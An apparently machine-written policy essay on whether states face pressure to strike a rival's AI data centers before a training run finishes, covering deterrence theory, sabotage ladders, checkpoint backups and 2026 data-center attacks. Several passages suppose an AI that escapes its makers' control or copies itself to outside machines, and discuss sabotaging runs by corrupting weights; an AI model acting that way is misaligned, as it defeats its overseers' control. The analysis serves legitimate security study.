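# The pressure to strike before a rival's AI training run is finished

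## The argument and the ideas behind it

Making a leading AI model takes an enormous computation, called a training run, in buildings that a rival state can find and damage. The run produces a set of files that the owner can copy, so keeping the model afterward takes only storage. A government that fears a rival's next model therefore has a reason to attack during the run and far less reason once it has ended.

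Strategists discuss the problem mostly in terms of the United States and China. The current debate dates from 2025 and has since entered ordinary policy work. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks.

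### What a training run makes, and where

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights start out random, so at first the model produces nonsense. During a training run, chips put a batch of examples through the model, measure the error in its outputs, calculate which way each weight should move to reduce that error, and adjust all the weights slightly. They repeat this with batch after batch for weeks or months, and the weights come to hold whatever the model has learned. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model and its training state, so that a hardware failure does not force them to start over.

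Most of the expense of developing an AI model goes into its weights. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a podcast interview from the GPT-4 period, the security researcher described weights as the culmination of costly computing power, training data and algorithmic improvements. He cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and costs were already rising quickly. Someone who obtains the file of weights pays none of these costs. This also matters to an attacker, because the value is in an unfinished computation until the run ends, and afterwards it is in a file that could be anywhere.

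Training needs a great deal of compute, meaning chips and computing capacity, in one place or nearly so, because the chips must keep pooling their results before each new round. Developers therefore pack them close together and join them with very fast links. According to *Data Center Warfare*, an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, training can use clusters of more than 100,000 graphics processors, and a single run could soon draw up to a gigawatt of electricity, enough to power a city. A site on that scale needs substations, cooling plant and a lot of construction, all visible to satellites. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes chips and power, though the same article puts the power at about half that of a training facility. The owner can run the model on other machines in other places.

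An AI project is exposed when a rival can find its sites and damage them. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, data centers are costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, and on March 1, 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon sites. Those strikes are evidence that the buildings are vulnerable, but weak evidence about sites deep inside a great power's own territory. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, judged that rivals probably can see and sabotage leading projects as long as training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but warned that this could change.

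### Why a state might fear the finished model

The argument holds only if the rival government sees the model as a threat to its own survival. None of this would worry a government that saw it as just another commercial product.

The more familiar worry is decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney describes the usual account of how a country could gain one. The country automates AI research, its AIs help build better AIs, and a small initial lead rapidly grows into an economic and then a military one. Writers on the subject call this feedback an intelligence explosion and its end result artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence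 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the military fears that follow. Such an AI might find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design an impenetrable missile defense, and the rival's nuclear arsenal would then no longer protect it.

Many people doubt this. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them, and others who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Stokes holds that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since its owner would first have to convert it into wealth and power, and might fail. Delaney adds that the size of the lead matters more than who reaches a given threshold a week earlier. These are good reasons to think the fear is exaggerated, but weaker reasons to think that no government will act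 on it. Rendall and colleagues note that even unjustified worries about a disarming first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

A separate worry is loss of control, where the rival's developers build a system that pursues its own goals and they cannot stop it. Delaney observes that, for China, an American superintelligence that had escaped its makers' control would be no better than American dominance. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Diplomatic promises not to abuse a decisive advantage do nothing to calm this fear, because the people who make them may not be in charge later.

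### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, builds a theory of deterrence on these fears. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They named the theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state holds back from an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project.

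Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, because sabotage is easy, and that it is a condition worth strengthening. Delaney separates these claims, which is useful because one can accept the description and still dislike the advice. He estimates a chance of about 25 percent that the description will hold, meaning that threats or attacks of this kind will slow AI development by at least six months. He multiplied three guesses to get this figure: 70 percent that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it, 60 percent that it would then attack effectively, and 60 percent that the United States would back down.

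The attacks form a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, which tells a state what its rival is building and where. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers spoil the run, for instance by tampering with the training data or the weights, so that the model turns out poor. Overt cyberattacks follow, and these do visible damage, perhaps to a data center's cooling or to the power plants that feed it. The last rung is kinetic (physical) attacks on the data centers themselves. Delaney extends the ladder to include assassinations of leading researchers, tactical nuclear strikes, and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across the continental United States. He thinks each step up is much less likely than the one below it.

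A government would presumably rather use cyberattacks or covert sabotage than bomb a data center. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's suggestion that cyberattacks on AGI systems might not provoke large-scale retaliation, along with the remark that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat bombing as a last resort. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that the milder options may stop working. If leading projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. Delay could also rule out the milder options, because covert sabotage needs access to the target, which an intelligence service may spend months arranging. A government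 that becomes alarmed late could be left with only a military strike.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that the pursuit of a breakthrough could "tempt rivals to act before their window closes," meaning before the end of the period in which they expect acting to be possible or useful. They mention this temptation as one of the dangers that make AI a matter for deterrence. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, thinks MAIM itself makes that danger worse because it relies on the threat of a first strike to keep order.

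### Preventive and preemptive strikes

Writers on MAIM often use "preventive" and "preemptive" interchangeably. Mazarr uses both for attacks on a rival's AI program, and Delaney calls such attacks pre-emptive. In the study of war, a state strikes preemptively when it attacks first because it believes the enemy's own attack is imminent, for example when the enemy's missiles are on their launchers. It strikes preventively when no enemy attack is imminent and it wants to stop a future shift in power.

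Bombing a data center to keep a rival from completing a model is preventive, because the unfinished model threatens nobody yet and the rival may have no plan to attack anyone. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, uses the word in this sense. Such a strike is easy to mistake for a preemptive one, which is meant to stop an imminent attack, because the model's completion is imminent. The deadline makes the strike as urgent as a preemptive one but doesn't justify it, since governments and lawyers have generally been readier to excuse a state that expects to be attacked tomorrow than one that expects to be weaker next year. The strike would be preemptive if the rival had finished the model and seemed about to use it in an attack.

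### The argument in five premises

The full argument concerns a dash, a rapid and concentrated effort to reach a decisive AI capability before rivals can respond. It also relies on a last useful moment, the latest time when a strike would still prevent the rival from getting the dangerous model.

1. **Finished weights survive the loss of the site that made them.** The owner can copy the file, move it and run the model on other machines. "What destroying a data center can and cannot undo" tests this premise, and looks at how far checkpoints protect an unfinished run as well.

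2. **A strike therefore denies the rival the model only if it comes before completion.** Later bombing might still reduce the compute available for inference, but the model would exist. Mazarr goes further: a state that reached superintelligence before anyone hit it could stop the other side from attacking at all. "When it becomes too late to strike" asks whether the end of training really is the last useful moment.

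3. **The would-be striker cannot see exactly when completion comes.** Stokes allows that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. Delaney points out that a state could add compute and enlarge its runs by small steps, so that no sudden jump ever gives its rivals a signal. "Judging a hidden project in little time" weighs what intelligence services could find out.

4. **So the striker must decide fast and on weak evidence.** In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a 2025 exercise built around a Chinese moonshot program for AGI, the responses that players recommended depended on how much time they thought they had left to act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine the bad outcome, in which a state considers firing missiles at a data center because it wrongly believes that the rival's best model is in training there. "Strike now or wait" examines whether a deadline does favor haste,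 and "Judging a hidden project in little time" returns to the quality of the evidence.

5. **So exposure, which should keep both sides cautious, becomes a reason to attack late in a dash.** Early on, a rival that can hit the site can afford to leave it alone, because the site will still be there next month and the threat will still mean something. Near the end the threat is about to lose its value, and the rival must use it or give it up. "Why exposed sites restrain less near the end of a dash" tests this step.

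A hypothetical case shows how the premises work together. Suppose analysts know only that a rival's run will end somewhere between day 80 and day 120, with every day equally likely. A government that waits until day 90 for better evidence accepts a one-in-four chance of being too late, and by day 100 the chance is one in two. If the analysts knew that the run would end on day 112, the government could spend 111 days checking its information and negotiating, though it would still face a hard choice on day 111. So the first two premises create the deadline, and the third creates most of the haste.

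The argument also assumes that one particular run matters enough to be worth a war, though this is not among the five premises. Mazarr doubts this. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across different fields and probably over a longer time than some advocates suggest. If he is right, no single run decides the contest, and a government that fails to strike before one is finished loses much less than the argument assumes.

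## What destroying a data center can and cannot undo

Premise 1 is that finished weights survive the loss of the site where they were trained. Whether they do, and whether an unfinished run's checkpoints do, depends on where the owner keeps copies. Bombing a data center destroys the chips, power equipment and building, along with any files stored only on the machines inside. The developer loses the whole run so far if all its checkpoints were stored only there, but if one survives elsewhere, it loses only the progress made since that checkpoint.

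Most of what a developer needs to start again is outside the data center. The training text for a large model might come to 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), which fill about 60 terabytes at four bytes each. The code is far smaller, and the people who wrote it mostly work in offices away from the chips. The developer also keeps what it learned from earlier experiments, including the ones that failed. So even if it lost every checkpoint, it would have to repeat the final training run but not the search for a design that works.

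### How fast an owner can copy a model

Leading American developers rarely publish how many weights, or parameters, their models have. Some Chinese companies release their weights for anyone to download, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had about one trillion in 2025. Two trillion is a reasonable round figure for a large model, though some may be bigger. Stored at one byte each, two trillion weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, which is modest for a data center, would transfer them in about 27 minutes. A model five times as large would take a little over two hours.

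A checkpoint is larger than the finished weights because it also holds the training state. Adam, a widely used training method, keeps two running averages for every weight. If the developer stores the weight and both averages at four bytes each, a checkpoint takes up 12 bytes per weight, or 24 terabytes for the same model.

| File | Size | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Time at 100 megabits per second |
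|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 44 hours |
| Full checkpoint | 24 terabytes | 5.3 hours | 22 days |
| Training text | 60 terabytes | 13 hours | 56 days |

Developers already save checkpoints often so that they can recover from interruptions. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 in 2024, nearly eight a day. But a copy in the same building is enough to recover from a failed chip, and developers publish little about how often they send checkpoints to another site. Judging by the table, a daily off-site copy would take little network capacity, occupying one 10-gigabit connection for less than a quarter of the day.

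Fear of theft is a reason not to keep off-site copies. Each extra copy gives a thief another place to look, so security specialists advise developers to keep weights on a few closely watched systems. Anthropic announced in 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Under a strict limit of 100 megabits per second, a daily off-site checkpoint is impossible, as the right-hand column of the table shows. The owner sets the limit and can lift it for its own backups, but a project so secretive that nothing leaves the building would lose everything if the building were destroyed.

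Copying a finished model is also much harder to observe than trucking enriched uranium out of a threatened plant, a case that "Whether governments act on closing windows" discusses. An attacker would therefore have to assume that a copy exists.

### The delay a strike buys

Suppose a run needs T days of computing and a strike lands on day t. Left alone, the developer would finish T − t days later. After the strike it spends m days moving to other machines. It then has to do the remaining T − t days of work and repeat l days of work, where l is the progress that no surviving checkpoint recorded. If the machines it can still use amount to a share r of the original compute, each day of work now takes 1/r days. The delay is the new time to completion minus the old one:

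delay = m + (T − t + l)/r − (T − t)

Suppose a strike hits a 90-day training run, and the developer needs two weeks to move and has half its compute left. If the developer sends a checkpoint off site every day, it loses one day of work. A strike on day 10 then leaves 81 days of work, which take 162 days at half speed. Adding the 14 days of moving and subtracting the 80 days the run would have needed anyway gives a delay of 96 days. A strike on day 80 leaves only 11 days of work, and the same calculation gives a delay of 26 days. If no checkpoint survives, the developer has to redo all the work, and the delay is 114 days for a strike on day 10 and 184 days for one on day 80.

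| Compute that survives | Checkpoints | Delay from a strike on day 10 | Delay from a strike on day 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (an equal cluster elsewhere) | Daily, off site | 15 days | 15 days |
| All (an equal cluster elsewhere) | None survives | 24 days | 94 days |
| Half | Daily, off site | 96 days | 26 days |
| Half | None survives | 114 days | 184 days |
| A quarter | Daily, off site | 258 days | 48 days |
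| A quarter | None survives | 294 days | 364 days |

If the developer keeps off-site copies of its work, an early strike causes the most delay. The attacker gains only by forcing the developer to finish the run on fewer chips, and less of the run is left each day. Without copies, a strike also destroys the finished work, which grows each day, so a strike in the last days causes the most delay. Delaney's test for whether this kind of deterrence works was a slowdown of at least six months. A strike that leaves the developer with half its compute never comes near that if the run is copied off-site daily.

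The pressure to strike at the last moment depends on how much the attacker loses by being a day late. If the developer has daily off-site checkpoints and resumes with half the compute, a strike in the final hours of the run delays the model by 16 days (two weeks to move, plus two days to redo one lost day at half speed). A strike after the model is finished and copied elsewhere doesn't delay it at all, so an attacker who misses the deadline loses 16 days of delay. If no checkpoint survives, the attacker loses 194. The value of striking therefore drops steeply at completion, as premise 2 requires, only when the developer has been careless or very secretive.

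An attacker would often not know which kind of developer it faced. Suppose it thinks the developer is equally likely to keep daily off-site copies or none. If half the compute survives, the average delay is 105 days whether the strike comes on day 10 or day 80, because the delay shrinks over the run for a developer with copies and grows by the same amount for one without. The attacker would then have no reason to hurry until the end of the run, when the expected delay would drop from 105 days to zero. The two changes cancel exactly only when r is one half. If a larger share of the compute survives, the average delay rises as the run goes on, which favors later strikes.

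The formula holds r fixed, though a developer facing an eight-month delay would buy or borrow more chips, so the largest figures in the table for early strikes are too high. It also treats a checkpoint from day 79 as worthless until the run ends, although that checkpoint is already a working model and may be nearly as good as the finished one. ("When it becomes too late to strike" discusses what should count as completion.) Finally, it assumes that the surviving copy is sound. If a saboteur corrupts the weights and nobody notices for 20 days, every copy from those days carries the flaw, so l is at least 20 however often the developer saved.

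### The data centers hit in 2026

Iran and Ukraine both attacked data centers in 2026. Neither country was trying to stop a training run, but the results give some idea of what l, m and r might be in practice.

Iranian drones damaged Amazon cloud facilities in the Gulf on March 1, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. Amazon said that drones hit two facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another landed close enough to damage a site in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work, according to Brookings. The Modern War Institute article describes the attacks as punishment for American companies and their customers in the region, and as a threat of more attacks. A month later,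 another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets.

Amazon's recovery from Iranian strikes on its data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain was slow, and at some sites it failed. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, quotes two updates that Amazon posted on September 15, six months after the strikes. Amazon divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers designed to fail separately so that customers can keep running when one zone goes down. In the Emirates, Amazon gave up on data that customers had stored only in one of the three zones, and was still working on the other two. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April, and the design could not withstand damage across several zones. Amazon gave up on everything that customers had stored only in that region.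 Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

The Bahrain case shows that a customer who keeps copies in two zones, which is ordinary good practice against fires and power cuts, can still lose both to a military campaign. An AI developer therefore needs a backup somewhere the same attacker will not hit in the same war.

Ukraine's drones struck three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, between October 8 and October 11. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukraine's own data centers. Yandex had six major sites and had practiced losing one by shutting it down and shifting its work to the others. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, after the third strike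 two sites had shut down completely and the cloud service had gone into emergency mode. Russians had trouble ordering taxis, making payments and reading email.

A month later Yandex said it had restored 97.16 percent of the customer data in its cloud. It could not recover the other 2.84 percent because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) puts the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, enough space for 50,000 copies of the two-terabyte model above. By December 2 the company had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on Disk, its consumer storage service, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and it has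 reason to reassure its customers, but it also admitted a permanent loss. As at Amazon, data survived where someone had copied it out of reach of the damage.

The evidence on chips is less clear. Two of the three Yandex sites housed the company's three supercomputers, which it uses to train language models. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), first published by the science outlet T-invariant, quoted four computing specialists who were convinced that the strikes had seriously damaged the company's computing capacity. Eleven days later Yandex said that all three were unharmed. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reported that the company had moved them out and was setting them up at new sites. The specialists had not inspected the machines, and Yandex gave no proof, so it is hard to know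 which account is right.

Both accounts suggest that the example's 14 days for moving are optimistic. If Yandex told the truth, its undamaged machines were still out of service 15 days after the last strike. If the specialists were right, recovery depends on replacement chips. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cited an estimate by the Russian newspaper Kommersant that deliveries of new equipment could take up to six months. The Council on Foreign Relations article says the supercomputers use American Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace.

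Off-site checkpoints help much less if the developer has no other suitable cluster and must wait about six months for new equipment. Even if the new equipment is as good as the old and only one day of progress is lost, a strike at any point in the run causes a delay of about 181 days. A strike in the last days then sets the rival back as much as an early one, and the attacker again loses a lot by missing the deadline. The last-minute pressure to strike therefore depends on whether the rival keeps copies elsewhere and whether it has a second large cluster on which to use them. A great power with dozens of big sites probably has a second cluster, though its developers may already be using it. A country with two or three sites that depends on imported chips may not have one.

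The Gulf and Russian cases are imperfect guides in other ways. Amazon and Yandex were mostly storing other people's data, and the customers who lost it had each chosen not to pay for backups. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on one run has a far stronger reason to copy its checkpoints. A determined great power could also do much more damage than drones in a regional war, and it might attack a leading AI project's backup sites too if it could find them.

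### What an attacker can still do after completion

The main objection to premise 2 is that the owner still needs chips to run the finished model, and an attacker who missed the deadline can destroy those chips. A later strike limits how many copies of the model can run at once, and therefore how much the owner gains from it.

A rough calculation shows how far a strike could limit the use of a finished model. Suppose each chip has 200 gigabytes of memory. A two-terabyte model would fit on ten chips, and doubling that to allow for the memory it uses while running gives 20 chips per copy. A cluster of 100,000 chips could then run 5,000 copies, each handling many requests at once. A strike that destroyed nine tenths of the cluster would leave enough chips for 500. That would severely set back an owner that wanted to put AI workers into every office and laboratory in the country, but not one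 that wanted the model to plan a single cyberattack. Twenty chips fit in one modern server rack, so an attacker would have to find and destroy almost every rack in the country to keep the model from running at all.

The value of a late strike therefore depends on what the attacker fears. If it fears an intelligence explosion, compute matters a lot, because the AIs that do the research run on chips, and so do their experiments. The most ambitious of these experiments, training the next model, again needs a large cluster. Suppose a strike after completion halves the owner's compute and rebuilding takes six months. The owner loses about three months of work at full capacity, and the next run starts later. That could be worth more to the attacker than the 26 days it would have gained by bombing on day 80. But a strike on day 80 destroys the same chips, so the attacker gets the 26-day delay as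 well as the lost months. Striking after completion therefore gives up some of the strike's value, but much less than all of it.

An attacker that fears loss of control gains less from a late strike. If the rival's model has already copied itself to machines outside its makers' control, destroying the data center that trained it does little. A late strike may also do little if the attacker fears one particular capability, such as designing a new weapon. The owner may need only a few hundred copies of the model working for a few weeks, and once the design exists, destroying the chips does not undo it.

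The owner can also make up for lost chips. Separate copies of a finished model don't have to exchange results, so the owner can run them at smaller and older sites that would be useless for a large training run. Much of this capacity is already dispersed. Brookings notes that companies gain from putting inference close to users, because answers arrive faster, and that AI data centers abroad already play an important part in serving people worldwide. Inference's share of the world's AI computing is uncertain. Brookings cites the International Energy Agency's view that energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference", a McKinsey projection that inference will overtake training from 2027, and a 2025 study by the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI that found the trend unclear. If the agency is right, destroying one training campus would leave most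 of a rival's inference capacity standing.

A developer that loses a data center may also be able to use rented or foreign machines. When Yandex ran short of capacity, it advised its customers to rent servers from three Russian competitors, two of which have sites in several cities. Yandex has also had servers in Kazakhstan since 2024. According to the Modern War Institute article, American and Chinese companies are both building heavily in Johor, in southern Malaysia. An attacker that wanted to cut off a rival's computing there would have to bomb a country that was not involved in the dispute. But a developer that rents machines must trust the provider with its model weights, or at least with the machines they run on, and a foreign government may withdraw access under pressure from the attacker. A state could more easily commandeer chips from its own companies.

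The compute needed to run a model also tends to fall after the model is finished. Engineers store the weights in fewer bits, or train a smaller model to imitate the large one on the tasks that matter most. If they cut the compute needed for a given task to a tenth within a year, an owner that had lost nine tenths of its chips could do as much of that task as before the strike, even without replacing any. Rivals with undamaged hardware would get the same improvements, though, so the owner would still be worse off relative to them.

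So a strike is worth less once the model is finished, but it still has some value. How much depends on the rival's backups, its spare clusters and what it wants the model for, and an attacker would have poor information about all three. One well-timed strike can delay an unfinished model by weeks or months. Limiting the use of a finished model means keeping its owner short of chips, so the attacker has to strike again each time the owner rebuilds or moves, as happened in Bahrain, where a second zone failed in April, and in Russia, where Ukraine followed the Yandex strikes within days by hitting a data center that Sberbank, the country's largest bank, was still building. Both campaigns were part of wars already under way, but a government that did this to another nuclear power in peacetime would be starting a war.

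## When it becomes too late to strike

Premise 2 is that a strike denies the rival the model only if it comes before completion, which so far has meant the last day of the training run. But developers train models in stages, use early versions and keep improving a model after its release, so it is often unclear which day should count as the last.

A strike comes too late once the rival has a surviving copy of the model that can do what the attacker fears, and has had the chips to use it. A good enough copy may exist weeks before the training run ends, but the rival may need months of computing afterwards to get what it wants from it.

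### What a strike achieves at each stage

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing. In post-training, developers teach it to use what it has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pre-training loss, which measures how badly the raw model predicts text, can forecast a model's strength after pre-training. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which is where models learn to solve science problems and write code. That stage matters a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index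 of benchmarks began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when leading developers turned to reinforcement learning.

A strike at the end of pre-training therefore comes before the model has learned much of what a rival would fear. But if a copy of the raw model survives, the owner can post-train it on other machines. Much of that work is running the model on practice tasks, which can be divided among separate groups of chips. Barnett and Scher thought that rivals could sabotage large pre-training runs fairly easily, but might get no early warning of a small amount of post-training on an existing model.

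Most people consider a model finished when post-training ends. A strike just before then prevents that version but doesn't prevent the owner from improving an earlier one. In *Refining MAIM*, discussed below, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley that favors an international halt to dangerous AI development, points out that a model's abilities can grow considerably after training. Developers can do more post-training, or write software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks, and they cannot fully foresee the results. They can also let the model compute for longer on each question, which needs no training.

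Copying the model off site takes minutes or hours, as the previous section showed, and once a copy exists, both bombing and threats become less effective. Before then, a rival that gives in to an ultimatum can stop the run and let inspectors see that the chips are idle. Afterwards, it may delete every copy and still be unable to convince anyone that it has. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI (2026) calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, since ordinary training already spreads many copies of the weights across different chips and saves many checkpoints. A government that wanted to be sure would have to control the use of the model instead, which Barnett considers much harder because running a model takes so few chips.

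Developers use new models in-house, including for AI research, before releasing them. An attacker that fears an intelligence explosion is worried about this stage, which can begin before the training run ends because a developer can use a checkpoint to write code while training continues. A strike then still destroys some of the owner's chips, but it does not remove what the owner's AI systems have already found. A better training method may fit in a few pages of text, and the owner can use it on whatever chips it has left.

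After a public release, a strike can still interrupt the service if the company sells access and keeps the weights on machines it controls. If the company publishes the weights, thousands of people download them, and bombing the company does not stop people from using the model. Release dates are also a poor guide to when training ended. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in early September that Google had released four smaller models but not its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had promised for June. An attacker that took the announced date as its deadline would have been wrong by months.

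Finally, somebody else may get the model by stealing the weights or by distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one's outputs). A strike on the original owner cannot remove the copy or the imitation. A government that was considering an attack may also no longer want to if it has stolen the model itself. Delaney lists this as one reason China might hold back, since it could expect to steal the weights and follow quickly, though with fewer chips it might not be competitive even with the same model. The economist Li Gan, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), modeled a follower six months behind the leader and calculated that 81 percent of its initial progress came from knowledge spreading from the leader. That figure depends on his assumptions and was not measured. If it is even roughly right, a follower that bombed the leader would destroy its own main source of progress.

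### When the deadline falls before or after the end of the run

Suppose a run takes 90 days and the developer saves a checkpoint off site on day 60. The finished model will have used 1.5 times as much compute as that checkpoint. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the slow end of that range, better methods provide a factor of 1.5 in about 4.4 months, and at the fast end in about 1.2 months. The checkpoint is therefore about one to four months of progress behind the finished model. A strike on day 80 would leave the rival with this checkpoint, which an attacker that fears the finished model should fear nearly as much.

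The estimate treats the run as a single stage, which slightly overstates the checkpoint's quality. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights toward the end of a run, and a checkpoint saved midway has not had them. The owner could do a shortened version of this final stage on another cluster. The attacker's deadline is therefore the day an off-site checkpoint first becomes good enough to be dangerous, and even the developer may not know which day that was.

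In other cases the deadline comes long after the training run ends. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could run 5,000 copies of a finished model. Suppose the attacker fears a weapons project that would keep all 5,000 busy for 180 days. If it destroys nine tenths of the chips on day 90, the remaining 500 copies need 900 days to do the other half of the work. The attacker can therefore wait three months after the model is finished and still delay the project by more than two years, provided the owner can't find chips elsewhere.

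### One giant run with a clear end

Premise 2 fits best when a single run is expected to produce an ability that no earlier model had, and no checkpoint is good enough until near the end. A government crash program might look like this. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has proposed an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang picture it as a desert compound that satellites could easily watch and rivals could attack.

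Such a run need not take long. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes post-training, and another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, a reasonable figure for a good 2023 chip, a cluster of 100,000 would finish 10^26 operations in about 29 days, and a cluster of 25,000 in a little under four months. Newer chips would be faster. Google's schedule gives a rough check. According to Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, Gemini 4 was in pre-training when Google reported its results in July 2026, and the first Gemini 4 model came out around the end of September. The rest of pre-training, post-training and testing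 took about ten weeks.

This case is doubtful because it assumes a sudden new ability. Delaney thinks a jump large enough to surprise China is unlikely, given how steady progress has been. Without such a jump, the model from the previous run is nearly as dangerous as the one in training, and a strike on the new run would come too late to stop the previous model.

### A stream of upgrades

Google released models in quick succession in the autumn of 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Neon scored 61 on the firm's intelligence index, one point more than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Carbon, and cost about 17 percent less per task. Aragon Research reported that Google planned new models and updates almost monthly.

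An attacker that stopped Neon would have denied Google a one-point gain and a discount. Developers can also make many such upgrades by further post-training the same pre-trained base, so there may be no large run to interrupt. Bombing would still destroy chips and slow every later upgrade, but it would have much the same effect a month earlier or later, so the end of any particular run hardly matters.

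A government may still have less time to respond as its rival adds chips. Gan models two countries that have agreed to pause, where one might cheat. The follower starts six months behind the frozen leader and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and compute doubles every six months. After two years the gap in ability is the same, but the follower could close it in 5.74 months. Gan calculates that the agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs once the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9. These numbers depend on payoffs that Gan assumed, but the mechanism also applies without an agreement. With more chips, a rival needs less time to get from an acceptable model to a dangerous one, so a government that lets one opportunity to strike pass can expect less notice of the next.

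### AI systems that improve their successors

When AI does much of the research, the danger comes from the research process, which no single training run represents. Hendrycks and colleagues call fully autonomous AI research an intelligence recursion. They give the example of an AI that works at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

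AI already does enough research to affect the pace of AI development. METR, a nonprofit that tests leading models, examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the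 estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is to tell when such a process has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document the company called it plausible that the speedup exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

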